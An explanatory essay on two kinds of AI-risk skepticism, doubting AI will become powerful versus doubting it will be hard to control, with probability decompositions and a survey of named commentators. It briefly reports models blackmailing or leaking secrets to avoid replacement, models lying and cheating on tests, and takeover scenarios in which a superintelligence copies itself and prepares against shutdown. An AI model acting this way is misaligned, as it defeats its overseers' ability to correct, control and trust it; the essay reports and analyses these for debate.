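# Two Kinds of AI-Risk Skepticism: Doubting That AI Will Be Powerful and Doubting That It Will Be Hard to Control

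## What are the two doubts, and why does it matter which one a skeptic holds?

AI-risk skepticism is the view that warnings of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are wrong or much too strong. The warnings mostly concern future systems. In the usual scenario, a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive work escapes its makers' control and pursues its own goals. In the worst case, humanity dies out.

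AI-risk skepticism can refer to two different doubts. Capability skepticism is doubt that AI will ever become highly capable, or that it will do so soon or by present methods. Alignment optimism is the view that highly capable AI would be easy enough to align or control that catastrophe is unlikely. "Highly capable" means matching or exceeding people at most cognitive work. Aligning a system means making it pursue what its makers or users intend, and controlling it means keeping the ability to oversee, correct or stop it, whatever its goals.

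Someone who doubts only that AI will be powerful may still believe that highly capable AI would be extremely dangerous, and someone who doubts only that it will be hard to control may expect highly capable AI within a few years. Common definitions of skepticism don't separate these views. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) adopts one that covers anybody who questions how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or whether safety research deserves the resources.

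### The chain of argument

The argument for catastrophic risk has three links:

1. Developers build highly capable AI.
2. They do not reliably align it or keep it under control.
3. The failure leads to catastrophe, and nobody corrects it in time.

Capability skeptics attack link 1. Alignment optimists grant link 1, at least for the sake of argument, and attack link 2 or link 3.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) divide the argument in nearly the same way in *AI Survival Stories*. Their first premise, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, corresponds to link 1. Their second, that if AI systems become extremely powerful they will destroy humanity, corresponds to links 2 and 3 together. They call a way in which humanity survives a "survival story," and each such story makes one of the premises false. But the first premise can be false for reasons that have nothing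 to do with skepticism. If governments ban the building of extremely powerful AI and the ban holds, humanity survives. Someone who expects this may still think the technology is both feasible and deadly. A low estimate for link 1 therefore does not show that someone is a capability skeptic unless we know the reason for it.

The best-known longer version of the chain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it, some systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and will also plan and understand their own situation. The next step is that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be harder to build than systems that do. The chain ends with humanity permanently disempowered.

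Doubts about AI planning and self-awareness are hard to assign to either kind of skepticism. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), first assumes that people have built superhuman AI, then asks whether it would be "goal-directed". Under this approach, someone who expects brilliant machines that pursue no goals is an alignment optimist. Someone who thinks that machines cannot plan at all is a capability skeptic, and Yampolskiy also includes that claim in his list of objections.

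Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that doomsday scenarios need a long run of if-then steps and collapse if any one of them fails. That is correct for a single chain, but there are other routes to disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover with damage to economic and political structures that builds slowly until some trigger causes irreversible collapse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates AI with misaligned goals from accidents and misuse, such as a small group designing a pathogen with AI's help. Misuse of that kind does not require AI as capable as a person, so it could still happen even if a capability skeptic is right about link 1.

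### Forms of capability skepticism

The strongest doubt about AI's power is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, will never exist. Yampolskiy reports that most people who call it impossible actually give it a very small probability, and seldom zero. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect the reasons for this doubt in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title. Some skeptics hold that intelligence needs a body, a childhood and a culture. Others hold that intelligence has no single scale, so it makes no sense to talk of its unlimited growth. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to the second group that AI would be dangerous if it were well above the human level, even without unlimited growth. That seems right, but it doesn't show that machines will reach that level.

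"Not soon" is a claim about dates and doesn't affect links 2 and 3. Yampolskiy responds that adequate safety methods may take even longer to develop than the AI. People often express this doubt by saying that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a rejoinder that overpopulation on Mars is far off and would be easy to manage, and that nobody is likely to cause it. The comparison therefore combines doubt about timing with optimism about alignment, and agreeing with it doesn't show which of the two someone accepts.

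A third form of this doubt is that AI will not become highly capable through large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and are the basis of most current assistants and agents. The older surveys make the more general complaint that no obvious path leads from current AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do) and that present methods may not scale. This is the weakest form, because if LLMs stall, another method may succeed, next year or next century, and doubts about LLMs have no bearing on whether that method would be easier to control.

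Skeptics of the last kind accept that AI will be intelligent but doubt that intelligence will make it powerful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give several versions of this doubt. One is that intelligence yields diminishing returns, because gaining knowledge requires physical experiments that can't be rushed. Another is that hacking can do damage but can't secure stable political power. A third is that humans came to dominate the planet with hands, vocal cords and upright posture as well as brains. Which link of the chain these skeptics reject depends on what "highly capable" means in link 1. If it refers to cognitive work, they accept link 1 and reject link 3, because they think the AI would try and fail. Carlsmith includes power in his definition of advanced capability, so under his definition they reject link 1. Under either definition this is capability skepticism, because it concerns what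 AI could achieve if it tried and doesn't depend on good design or oversight. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the links has to choose one definition and count the doubt only once.

### Forms of alignment optimism

AI is "safe by default" if ordinary development produces safe systems without special effort. One argument for this view is that people became less violent as they became more educated, so a superintelligence would be even kinder. Yampolskiy replies that intelligence does not imply benevolence. The argument is also weak because it extrapolates from one species.

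Grace gives a reason to doubt that AI will be hard to control. The classic fear depends on AI being a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever best serves some fixed measure of success. More resources and control help with almost any such measure, so the system comes into conflict with everyone else. But a machine can tend to produce an outcome without seizing every opportunity to produce it. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, which tidies reliably but would never look for a strange new way to make the house tidy. Buyers who cannot state their wishes precisely have reason to prefer such machines, because a maximizer would keep surprising them. Commercial demand might therefore stop well short of dangerous maximizers. Grace presents this as a gap in the case for risk and leaves open how wide it is.

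A more modest optimist expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe. Developers test their products, and products that misread what people want fail in the market. Grace's reasoning about training also fits this view. The values an AI learns need not match human values exactly, because humans differ from one another too, but they have to be close enough. She notes that image generators learn what faces look like and almost never leave out the nose, and she suggests that a system trained on human values might come similarly close. She makes an important exception for the possibility that training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. The values of such a system could differ from human values by any amount. Much of the disagreement over ordinary engineering is about how likely this outcome is.

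Other optimists make no claim about an AI's goals. They think people could keep control of a misaligned system by limiting its autonomy, having other AIs monitor it, or switching it off. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' cases down into chains of reasoning. It attributes the argument from oversight and shutdown to four speakers on the optimistic side, and the argument that alignment will prevent a loss of control to only one. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that optimists have alignment in mind.

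The argument from control may also depend on an assumption about how capable AI will be. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes whether AI systems will have "control-undermining capabilities" from whether they would use them. Someone who trusts the off switch because they think no machine will be clever enough to get around it is relying on capability skepticism. Their trust counts as alignment optimism only if they expect the switch to work on a highly capable system.

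The last form accepts that control may fail but holds that people would recover, because systems will fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, and engineers will learn from the small failures. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related case as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, perhaps give it access to weapons, and then fail to shut it down. They could stop at any of these steps. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that anyone relying on the later checkpoints underrates what a superintelligence could do, since it could copy itself, break into networks and prepare for a shutdown in advance. They find the decision whether to build it at all more promising, but it depends on people recognizing the danger in time and cooperating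 to avoid it.

### The priority objection

Many critics of AI-risk warnings make neither claim. They say other harms deserve attention first: biased algorithms, lost privacy, misinformation, unemployment, or problems outside AI such as climate change.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the best-known version as the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and draws politicians toward hypothetical systems. As a result, the argument goes, present harms go unaddressed. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order covered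 bias, fraud and job displacement. A 2023 analysis they rely on found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady. This evidence covers a short period, is largely American, and cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

The objection is independent of both doubts because it concerns how to spend limited attention. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely could still put present harms first, believing that nobody knows how to reduce the larger danger, and someone who thinks it very unlikely could still want a few researchers working on it. In practice, speakers often support the objection with a doubt. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the extinction claim speculative, said that a superintelligent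 system would care about human values, and complained about lost focus, all within a few sentences. A useful test is whether the critic would still rank present harms first if highly capable AI were a year away and as likely as not to end in disaster. If not, the objection rests on a doubt about link 1 or the later links.

### Overall risk and conditional risk

Overall risk is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, with no assumption about how capable AI becomes. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that highly capable AI is built. The two are related by a simple product:

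**Overall risk = P(highly capable AI) × conditional risk**

The short formula leaves out catastrophes that happen without highly capable AI, such as the misuse and slow-collapse cases above. A complete formula would add a term for them on the right-hand side. Conditional risk is the chance that alignment and control fail, multiplied by the chance that such a failure becomes an uncorrected catastrophe. A conditional risk of 1.1% could come from an 11% chance of failure and a 10% chance that the failure becomes such a catastrophe, or from many other pairs.

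Suppose Skeptic A gives highly capable AI a probability of 0.02 and puts conditional risk at 0.5, while Skeptic B gives it 0.9 and puts conditional risk at 0.011. A's overall risk estimate is 1% and B's is 0.99%, so both would say "about 1%" if asked for a single number.

| Situation | Skeptic A | Skeptic B |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 1% |
| Highly capable AI exists | 1 × 0.5 = 50% | 1 × 0.011 = 1.1% |
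| Still uncertain whether it will exist, but both now put conditional risk at 0.5 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |

The arrival of highly capable AI divides each overall estimate by the probability that the skeptic had given to that arrival. A's risk goes up fifty times, B's by a ninth. Bad news about control works the other way round. It can never lift A above 2% as long as A thinks highly capable AI that unlikely, whereas B has almost no such ceiling. (The second row assumes that the arrival carries no news about control. In reality it would carry plenty, and a run of well-behaved systems along the way should bring A's 50% down.)

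This is why we learn so little when someone says only that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report* records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that merits attention because the stakes are so high. A and B could both be among those who consider it implausible.

Even when someone reports the factors, the date can make them misleading. A "not soon" skeptic might give highly capable AI a 2% chance by 2035 and a 60% chance by 2100. If the conditional risk is 50%, the overall risk is 1% from AI built by 2035 and 30% from AI built by 2100. This person is a skeptic about the next decade but close to an alarmist about the century.

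The two factors also depend on the threshold for powerful AI. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. They also think human-level AI is 60% likely and harmless unless it becomes superintelligent. If the threshold is superintelligence, the factors are 0.02 and 0.5, which is A's profile. If it is human-level AI, they are 0.6 and roughly 0.017, which is much closer to B's. The beliefs and the product are the same in both cases. Sources use widely different thresholds (Grace writes of superhuman AI, Cappelen and colleagues of extremely powerful AI), so a probability from one does not apply to another.

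### What each skeptic should want from policy

Before highly capable AI exists, A and B can sign the same letter against heavy regulation. A thinks AI powerful enough to be dangerous will probably never be built, while B thinks people will probably be able to control it. Both still have reason to act, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eighty million, but they should want different things done in the meantime.

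A should most want tests that would show AI approaching the threshold, and an agreement made in advance about what happens if it does. A should also want some work on alignment and control now, because that work may take longer than the last stretch of progress in capability. The agreement has to take effect early, because if A waits until highly capable AI is running, A has already accepted a risk that A puts at about one in two. Swoboda and colleagues give reasons to think that improvising at that stage would go badly. Developers have failed to predict some of their models' abilities, experts would struggle to agree that a new system was dangerous, and competitors gain by playing the danger down. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in a 2023 open letter.

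Once AI reaches the threshold, A should support measures as drastic as any the most worried people propose, including a halt. A skeptic who is not alarmed at that point did not really hold a conditional risk of 0.5, and also doubted that AI would be hard to control. Whether those two doubts are consistent is a separate question.

B expects highly capable AI and should plan for its effects on jobs, its misuse and the power it could give to those who control it. Beyond that, B's policy depends on why B is optimistic. If B thinks AI is safe by default, B can do without a special safety program. If B thinks ordinary engineering will make AI safe, someone still has to do that engineering, so B should want testing standards and liability for failures. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that intense competition may lower the chance that developers do enough of this work, and B should take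 that warning seriously. If B relies on control, B should insist that operators maintain functioning off switches and keep AI away from weapons. If B relies on recovery, B should want prompt reporting of incidents and essential services that can run without AI.

The arrival of highly capable AI barely changes B's estimate, which already assumed it would come. Evidence that aligned systems are hard to make, or that control does not hold, should change B's mind. So A and B stop being allies once highly capable AI arrives, because A joins the people calling for a stop and B still opposes them.

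### How existing classifications sort the objections

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts about three dozen objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical category includes both doubts, "superintelligence is impossible" and "superintelligence would (probably) not be catastrophic", along with the claims that people can always turn AI off and that AI has no body. Other versions of the doubts appear in other categories. "Too far" and "no obvious path" are under priorities with "something else is more important", presumably because distance is a common reason for working on other things first. The idea that superintelligence will be benevolent is under ethics, and the idea that the problem is so easy that it will solve itself is under miscellaneous.

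The survey even includes the opposite of alignment optimism, "AI can't be safe", because some people conclude from it that safety research is a waste of effort. Yampolskiy sorts the objections in order to rebut them, and the arrangement works well enough for that, but it doesn't help a reader work out what a given skeptic would think if capable AI turned up. He does say that people who call superintelligence impossible will typically agree that it could be harmful if it existed. Those people match skeptic A, though he doesn't say how many there are. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who divides the responses into denial that the problem is real, deflection from it, and instant solutions. Deflection corresponds roughly to the priority objection and instant solutions to one kind of alignment optimism, but denial can come from either doubt.

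Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort arguments by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each. Some of their headings come close to separating the two doubts. Capability skepticism falls mostly under time, uncertainty and impossibility, alignment optimism falls mostly under "We Will Be in Control" and large assumptions of faith, and the priority objection has its own heading. But each group also includes arguments of other kinds. The claim that systems will fail in small ways first, which is optimism about recovery, appears under time. The argument that a doomsday machine would be too unstable ever to become intelligent, which denies the combination of high capability and catastrophic goals, appears under impossibility. The claim that an intelligence explosion (an AI improving itself in a runaway cycle) rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, which is a doubt about capability, appears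 in the section on control. Since they treat every argument as an error to correct, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have little need to ask which errors one person could hold at the same time.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of three arguments separately, which makes it easy to see what someone making each argument concedes. Someone making the Checkpoints argument explicitly accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence might emerge with goals that conflict with human values. This is alignment optimism, in the forms that rely on control and recovery. The Distraction Argument is the priority objection. According to the third, the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so society should work on those failings and need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. This is also largely a priority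 objection, and Swoboda and colleagues observe that it does not address whether superintelligent AI would pose an existential risk. None of the three is a case for capability skepticism. They were chosen for their popularity in the media, and the paper does not separately examine the claim that highly capable AI will not arrive, which is the whole basis of skeptic A's calm.

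## Who doubts capability, who doubts that control is hard, and who doubts both?

The two doubts can combine in four ways. The table places some well-known people by what they said in 2025 and 2026, except Andreessen, whose entry is based on essays from 2023.

| | Expects highly capable AI | Doubts that it will come soon or from present methods |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it would be hard to control | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists; Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist; Steven Byrnes, alignment researcher |
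| Thinks control would be manageable | Marc Andreessen, investor; Jan Leike, alignment researcher | Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists; Steven Pinker, psychologist |

Several of these people would want to qualify their entries, because their answers depend on the AI system and the date they have in mind. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are missing from the table. They think highly capable AI is so far-fetched that they don't say how hard it would be to control.

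### Marcus: LLMs are weak and still can't be controlled

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has long argued that LLMs will not lead to AGI. In *The last few months have been devastating* (October 2025), he wrote that hopes of reaching AGI with LLMs had collapsed. He cited Apple research on how "reasoning" models fail on problems that differ from their training data, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which he thought was late and fell short.

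He had set out his reasons at length that summer and reprinted them in 2026 in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argued that LLMs failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. They invented facts, lacked a stable model of the world and could not judge how likely their beliefs were to be true. They needed human intervention almost everywhere. He also pointed to self-driving cars, which could get around Menlo Park a decade earlier but had not yet been tested in a Buffalo winter. He found it absurd to expect solutions to all of these problems within two or three years, since nobody had a principled solution to any of them.

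Part of that list is now out of date. In 2025 Marcus saw no evidence that LLMs could outcompete human scientists at anything but menial work, such as completing code. In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledged in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that LLMs had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They deny that this amounts to general intelligence, which they say requires flexibility in the real world. They may be right, but that flexibility is much harder to test than the ability to count letters.

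Marcus thinks LLMs are weak but still dangerous. His *LLMs* (June 2025) discusses an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Marcus thinks an LLM predicts text and doesn't want anything, but that the text may be an instruction that kills somebody if a person or machine carries it out. On his account, giving power to a system that doesn't understand its orders is dangerous even if the system isn't highly capable. In December 2025 he told an audience that "you can't really align them" and that the alignment problem needs a much stronger solution (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

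His view of extinction is different. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that machines are not yet superintelligent, "though presumably" they will be eventually. He said they are not trying to take over now and won't be soon. He added that even a superintelligence with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and that he has never seen a convincing account of one. In the chain of argument, he doubts link 1 for this decade, accepts much of link 2, and doubts that link 3 leads all the way to extinction.

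Gary Marcus's conditional risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe, because he sounds like an optimist about extinction but not about many deaths. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, he warned that AI will cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework is enough. He also wants far more work on AI safety, because even ten or twenty years would not be long.

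### Byrnes: LLMs will stall, and their successor will be worse

Steven Byrnes is even more certain than Marcus that LLMs are a dead end. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He predicts that LLMs will never do this, whatever developers add to them. But he thinks some algorithm can, because human brains do it and the brain's design is simple enough to fit in our genome. He expects somebody to find a similar algorithm and guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050.

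This doubt about LLMs makes Byrnes more afraid of AI. He thinks the new kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent, and that one consumer gaming chip might be enough to train a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of people could build it, there would be almost no warning, and governments would gain little from monitoring giant data centers.

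In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) expects brain-like AI to be ruthless because of how it would learn. He attributes the abilities of LLMs almost entirely to imitation. An LLM learns to predict what people write and then writes it, so it picks up human decency along with human skill. A brain-like AI would instead learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal, and would observe people without copying them. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches a man stand in line for ice cream learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the line without already wanting some. Most humans also have social instincts that make them want to fit in. An AI without such instincts would treat people as part of its surroundings to exploit, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward signal that would produce these instincts.

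The argument depends heavily on how much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. Byrnes puts it at 99% and illustrates this with guessed numbers for a model attempting a hard mathematical proof. An untrained model succeeds with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on text raises this to 0.1%, and later training, mostly reinforcement learning, raises it to 30%. If we count each tenfold increase as one step, imitation accounts for 47 of about 49.5 steps, or 95%. But the last two and a half steps turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. Byrnes accepts that the balance may shift as developers use more reinforcement learning, and says people should then worry more about LLMs.

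Byrnes (February 2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) that his fear doesn't depend on his doubt about LLMs. He writes that LLMs may keep getting their abilities from imitation and so never get far beyond what humans have written, in which case some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence first. Or developers may change LLMs so that they search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He thinks only this kind of search can produce superintelligence, and that it brings ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

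A commenter on the essay objected that an LLM with further training might pursue results and still keep humanlike goals, since it started from human text. In reply, Byrnes imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. To build up new sciences as humanity did, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this method would have to be based on pursuing results. Over the centuries, he argues, using it would dilute what they had learned from human text. Nobody has run such an experiment, so the commenter could still be right.

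In June 2026, Byrnes still expected superintelligence to be scheming and ruthless unless someone made a breakthrough in alignment (Byrnes 2026, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*).

Marcus and Byrnes agree that LLMs won't lead to AGI, but they disagree about whether an alternative would be safer. Marcus thinks nobody can control LLMs, and his best hope is an alternative that is more transparent and follows instructions better. Byrnes thinks today's LLMs are mostly nice and dreads the alternative. He complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful already advertise their work as safer and more controllable.

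### Bender, Hanna and the harms of overrated AI

Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) presents "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They describe harms that are happening now: employers use the technology as an excuse to make jobs worse, companies take writers' and artists' work without permission, and institutions replace doctors, teachers and social services with unreliable software. These harms can happen even if the software doesn't live up to the hype, because they depend on people believing it.

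Bender responded to the Coxon affair in the same spirit. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (autumn 2026), she objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert, and calls for many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. The article adds its own list of harms, including energy-hungry data centers, lost jobs and floods of low-quality content, and notes that none requires AI powerful enough to displace humanity.

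Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, links AI's weakness to harm most explicitly. He is an artist who studies glitches in AI systems, and he finds the systems fragile and "hopelessly stupid". He thinks the greatest risk is misplaced faith in them, and that telling officials superhuman AI is six to ten years away encourages them to trust today's systems with work those systems can't do.

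These critics are capability skeptics, but they shouldn't be counted as alignment optimists. Their view that companies can't be trusted with a chatbot gives no reason to trust those companies with a superintelligence. They mainly make the priority objection, supported by a doubt about link 1, and they don't estimate conditional risk.

### Andreessen, Leike and the case for manageable control

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the boldest version of this view in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He expected AI to provide every child with a tutor and every scientist with a collaborator. He dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people as a category error, arguing that it is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no evolved drive to survive. He was claiming that AI is safe by default. But tutors and collaborators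 work under human direction, so it is unclear how far his confidence extends to systems that run projects on their own.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, bases his view on engineering results. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that he had never been more optimistic. A year earlier, he had written a worried memo to colleagues after heavy use of reinforcement learning produced models that lied and cheated on tests. Since then, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's main alignment test, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still.

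In June 2025 Marcus wrote that nobody in the industry knew how to stop models from resorting to blackmail and similar behavior. Leike reports that some extra training data and prompts reduced this behavior to essentially zero, beginning with Sonnet 4.5. If so, Marcus was proved wrong about it within months, at least on Anthropic's own tests. Leike calls the main test very imperfect. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, though he estimates that this explains little of the improvement.

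Although he is optimistic about current models, whose work people can still read and understand, he says that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. His plan is to build an AI about as good as humans at alignment research, check that it is trustworthy, and let it work on the harder problem. One reader replied that many copies of one model would share the same subtle errors, so there would be no independent check to catch them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which another Anthropic researcher wrote for colleagues and later published, is similarly positive about current models, describing most of them as "pretty well aligned".

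Other researchers have moved in Leike's direction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that models pick up human values from human text, and that developers can safely fail many times because progress is smooth and no single new model will be able to seize a decisive advantage. In January David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

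A figure of 5–8% is optimistic compared with Dalrymple's much higher earlier one, but as Transformer notes, a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky: no comfort from either doubt

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20% and warns that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Prospect reports that he was asked on British television on September 9, 2026, about an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that the chance of human extinction within a decade is above 10%. Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable".

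Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, worries most about agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. Marcus reported in June 2025 that Bengio had even suggested banning general-purpose agents. That same month Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. He therefore sees a possible way to make powerful AI safe, but he doesn't think the industry is pursuing it.

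Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). This thesis puts the risk close to 100% if such a system is built, but it includes no prediction of whether or when that will happen, so a capability skeptic could accept it. Lawfare finds the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system, all of which are open questions.

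Hinton is much further from Yudkowsky than from Dalrymple, although the table puts him with Yudkowsky. Byrnes draws a line in the same place, between a larger group of worried people who put the chance of extinction at 5–50% if progress continues and a smaller group who consider even 50% wildly optimistic. Byrnes belongs to the smaller group, so although he is sure that LLMs will stall, he is more frightened than most people who expect them to succeed.

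### People who hold both doubts

The best-known people in this group are LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor. Pinker probably belongs with them. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) quotes Pinker's version of the objection that intelligence has no single scale, and Pinker's description of his own work as giving reasons AI might not be so dangerous.

### Which AI, and by when?

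A single cell can't hold the views of Marcus, Byrnes or Leike. Separate questions about today's systems and later ones give a better picture:

| | Will LLMs lead to highly capable AI? | Can people control today's LLMs? | Could people control what comes later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No | No | Perhaps, with a different architecture |
| Byrnes | No | Mostly, though less so with more reinforcement learning | Not without a breakthrough |
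| Leike | Yes, at least to human-level alignment research | Increasingly | Probably at human level; unsolved for superintelligence |

Whether someone sounds like a skeptic depends as much on the date being discussed as on the system. Byrnes expects superintelligence, and probably disaster, by 2050, but he could sound like a capability skeptic if asked about 2030, which is the very start of his range. Marcus also expects superintelligence eventually, so he may not be as calm about the middle of the century as he is about this decade.

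The label "skeptic" covers more than one camp. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* calls Marcus a "critic/skeptic of AI", and Salvaggio uses the word for himself. Byrnes rejects the industry's hopes for LLMs more firmly than either of them, yet he calls himself a "doomer". In these cases the label seems to reflect a person's attitude to the AI industry more than their estimate of the danger. Readers also can't infer from the label what a person wants done. Marcus wants companies held liable for the harm they cause, Salvaggio wants something like car safety rules, and Andreessen wants companies to build as fast as they can.

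## Can one person consistently hold both doubts?

A person can hold both doubts without contradiction, as LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor do. Saying that AI will not become highly capable, and that people could control it if it did, is what lawyers call arguing in the alternative. A lawyer might argue that the client was out of town on the night of the murder, and that even if he had been in the house, he could not have got at the gun. It is harder to say whether one person's reasons for the two doubts are consistent with each other, and some popular reasons are not.

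### Arguing in the alternative and the borrowed kettle

The argument is valid because the usual kind of catastrophe requires both highly capable AI and a failure to control it, so ruling out either one is enough. Someone who argues against both still has one argument if the other fails to persuade, so a listener who feels sure that AI will become powerful still has to answer the claim that it won't be hard to control.

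Sigmund Freud told a story about a defense that looks similar but fails. A neighbor accuses a man of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Freud remarked that the man must be acquitted if even one of these excuses holds. But the man asserts all three outright, and they cannot all be true, because he could not have returned the kettle undamaged if he never borrowed it.

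The man accused of damaging a borrowed kettle could make his excuses consistent by adding the word "if". He could say that he never borrowed the kettle, that if he did, it already had holes, and that if it had no holes then, it had none when he gave it back. Each excuse now applies only if the one before it fails, so they no longer contradict each other. A skeptic who says "AI will never be powerful, and we will keep our powerful AI on a short leash" makes the man's original mistake, and can repair it by saying that AI will never be powerful, but that if it is, we will keep it on a short leash.

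Even the repaired defense has a weakness. If the man never borrowed the kettle, he needs some other way of knowing that it had holes. Similarly, a skeptic who thinks highly capable AI will never exist needs some reason to think that it would be controllable, and that reason can't be that AI is weak.

Textbook logic can hide this, because in its simplest systems an if-then sentence counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Someone certain that AI will never be powerful could therefore assert both "if it were powerful, it would be controllable" and "if it were powerful, it would kill everyone" without further argument. Read that way, neither sentence gives any information about powerful AI.

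### Counting weakness twice

Probability theory also allows both factors to be low. But the conditional risk is the risk if AI becomes highly capable, so a skeptic has to estimate it by assuming that capability skepticism is wrong.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the general point with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing an ace is 1 in 13. If you draw one and keep it, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance of drawing another is 1 in 17. Using 1 in 13 for both draws ignores the effect of the first draw on the second. This error is small with cards but can be much larger with AI, because the arrival of highly capable AI would change the situation far more than removing one ace changes a pack.

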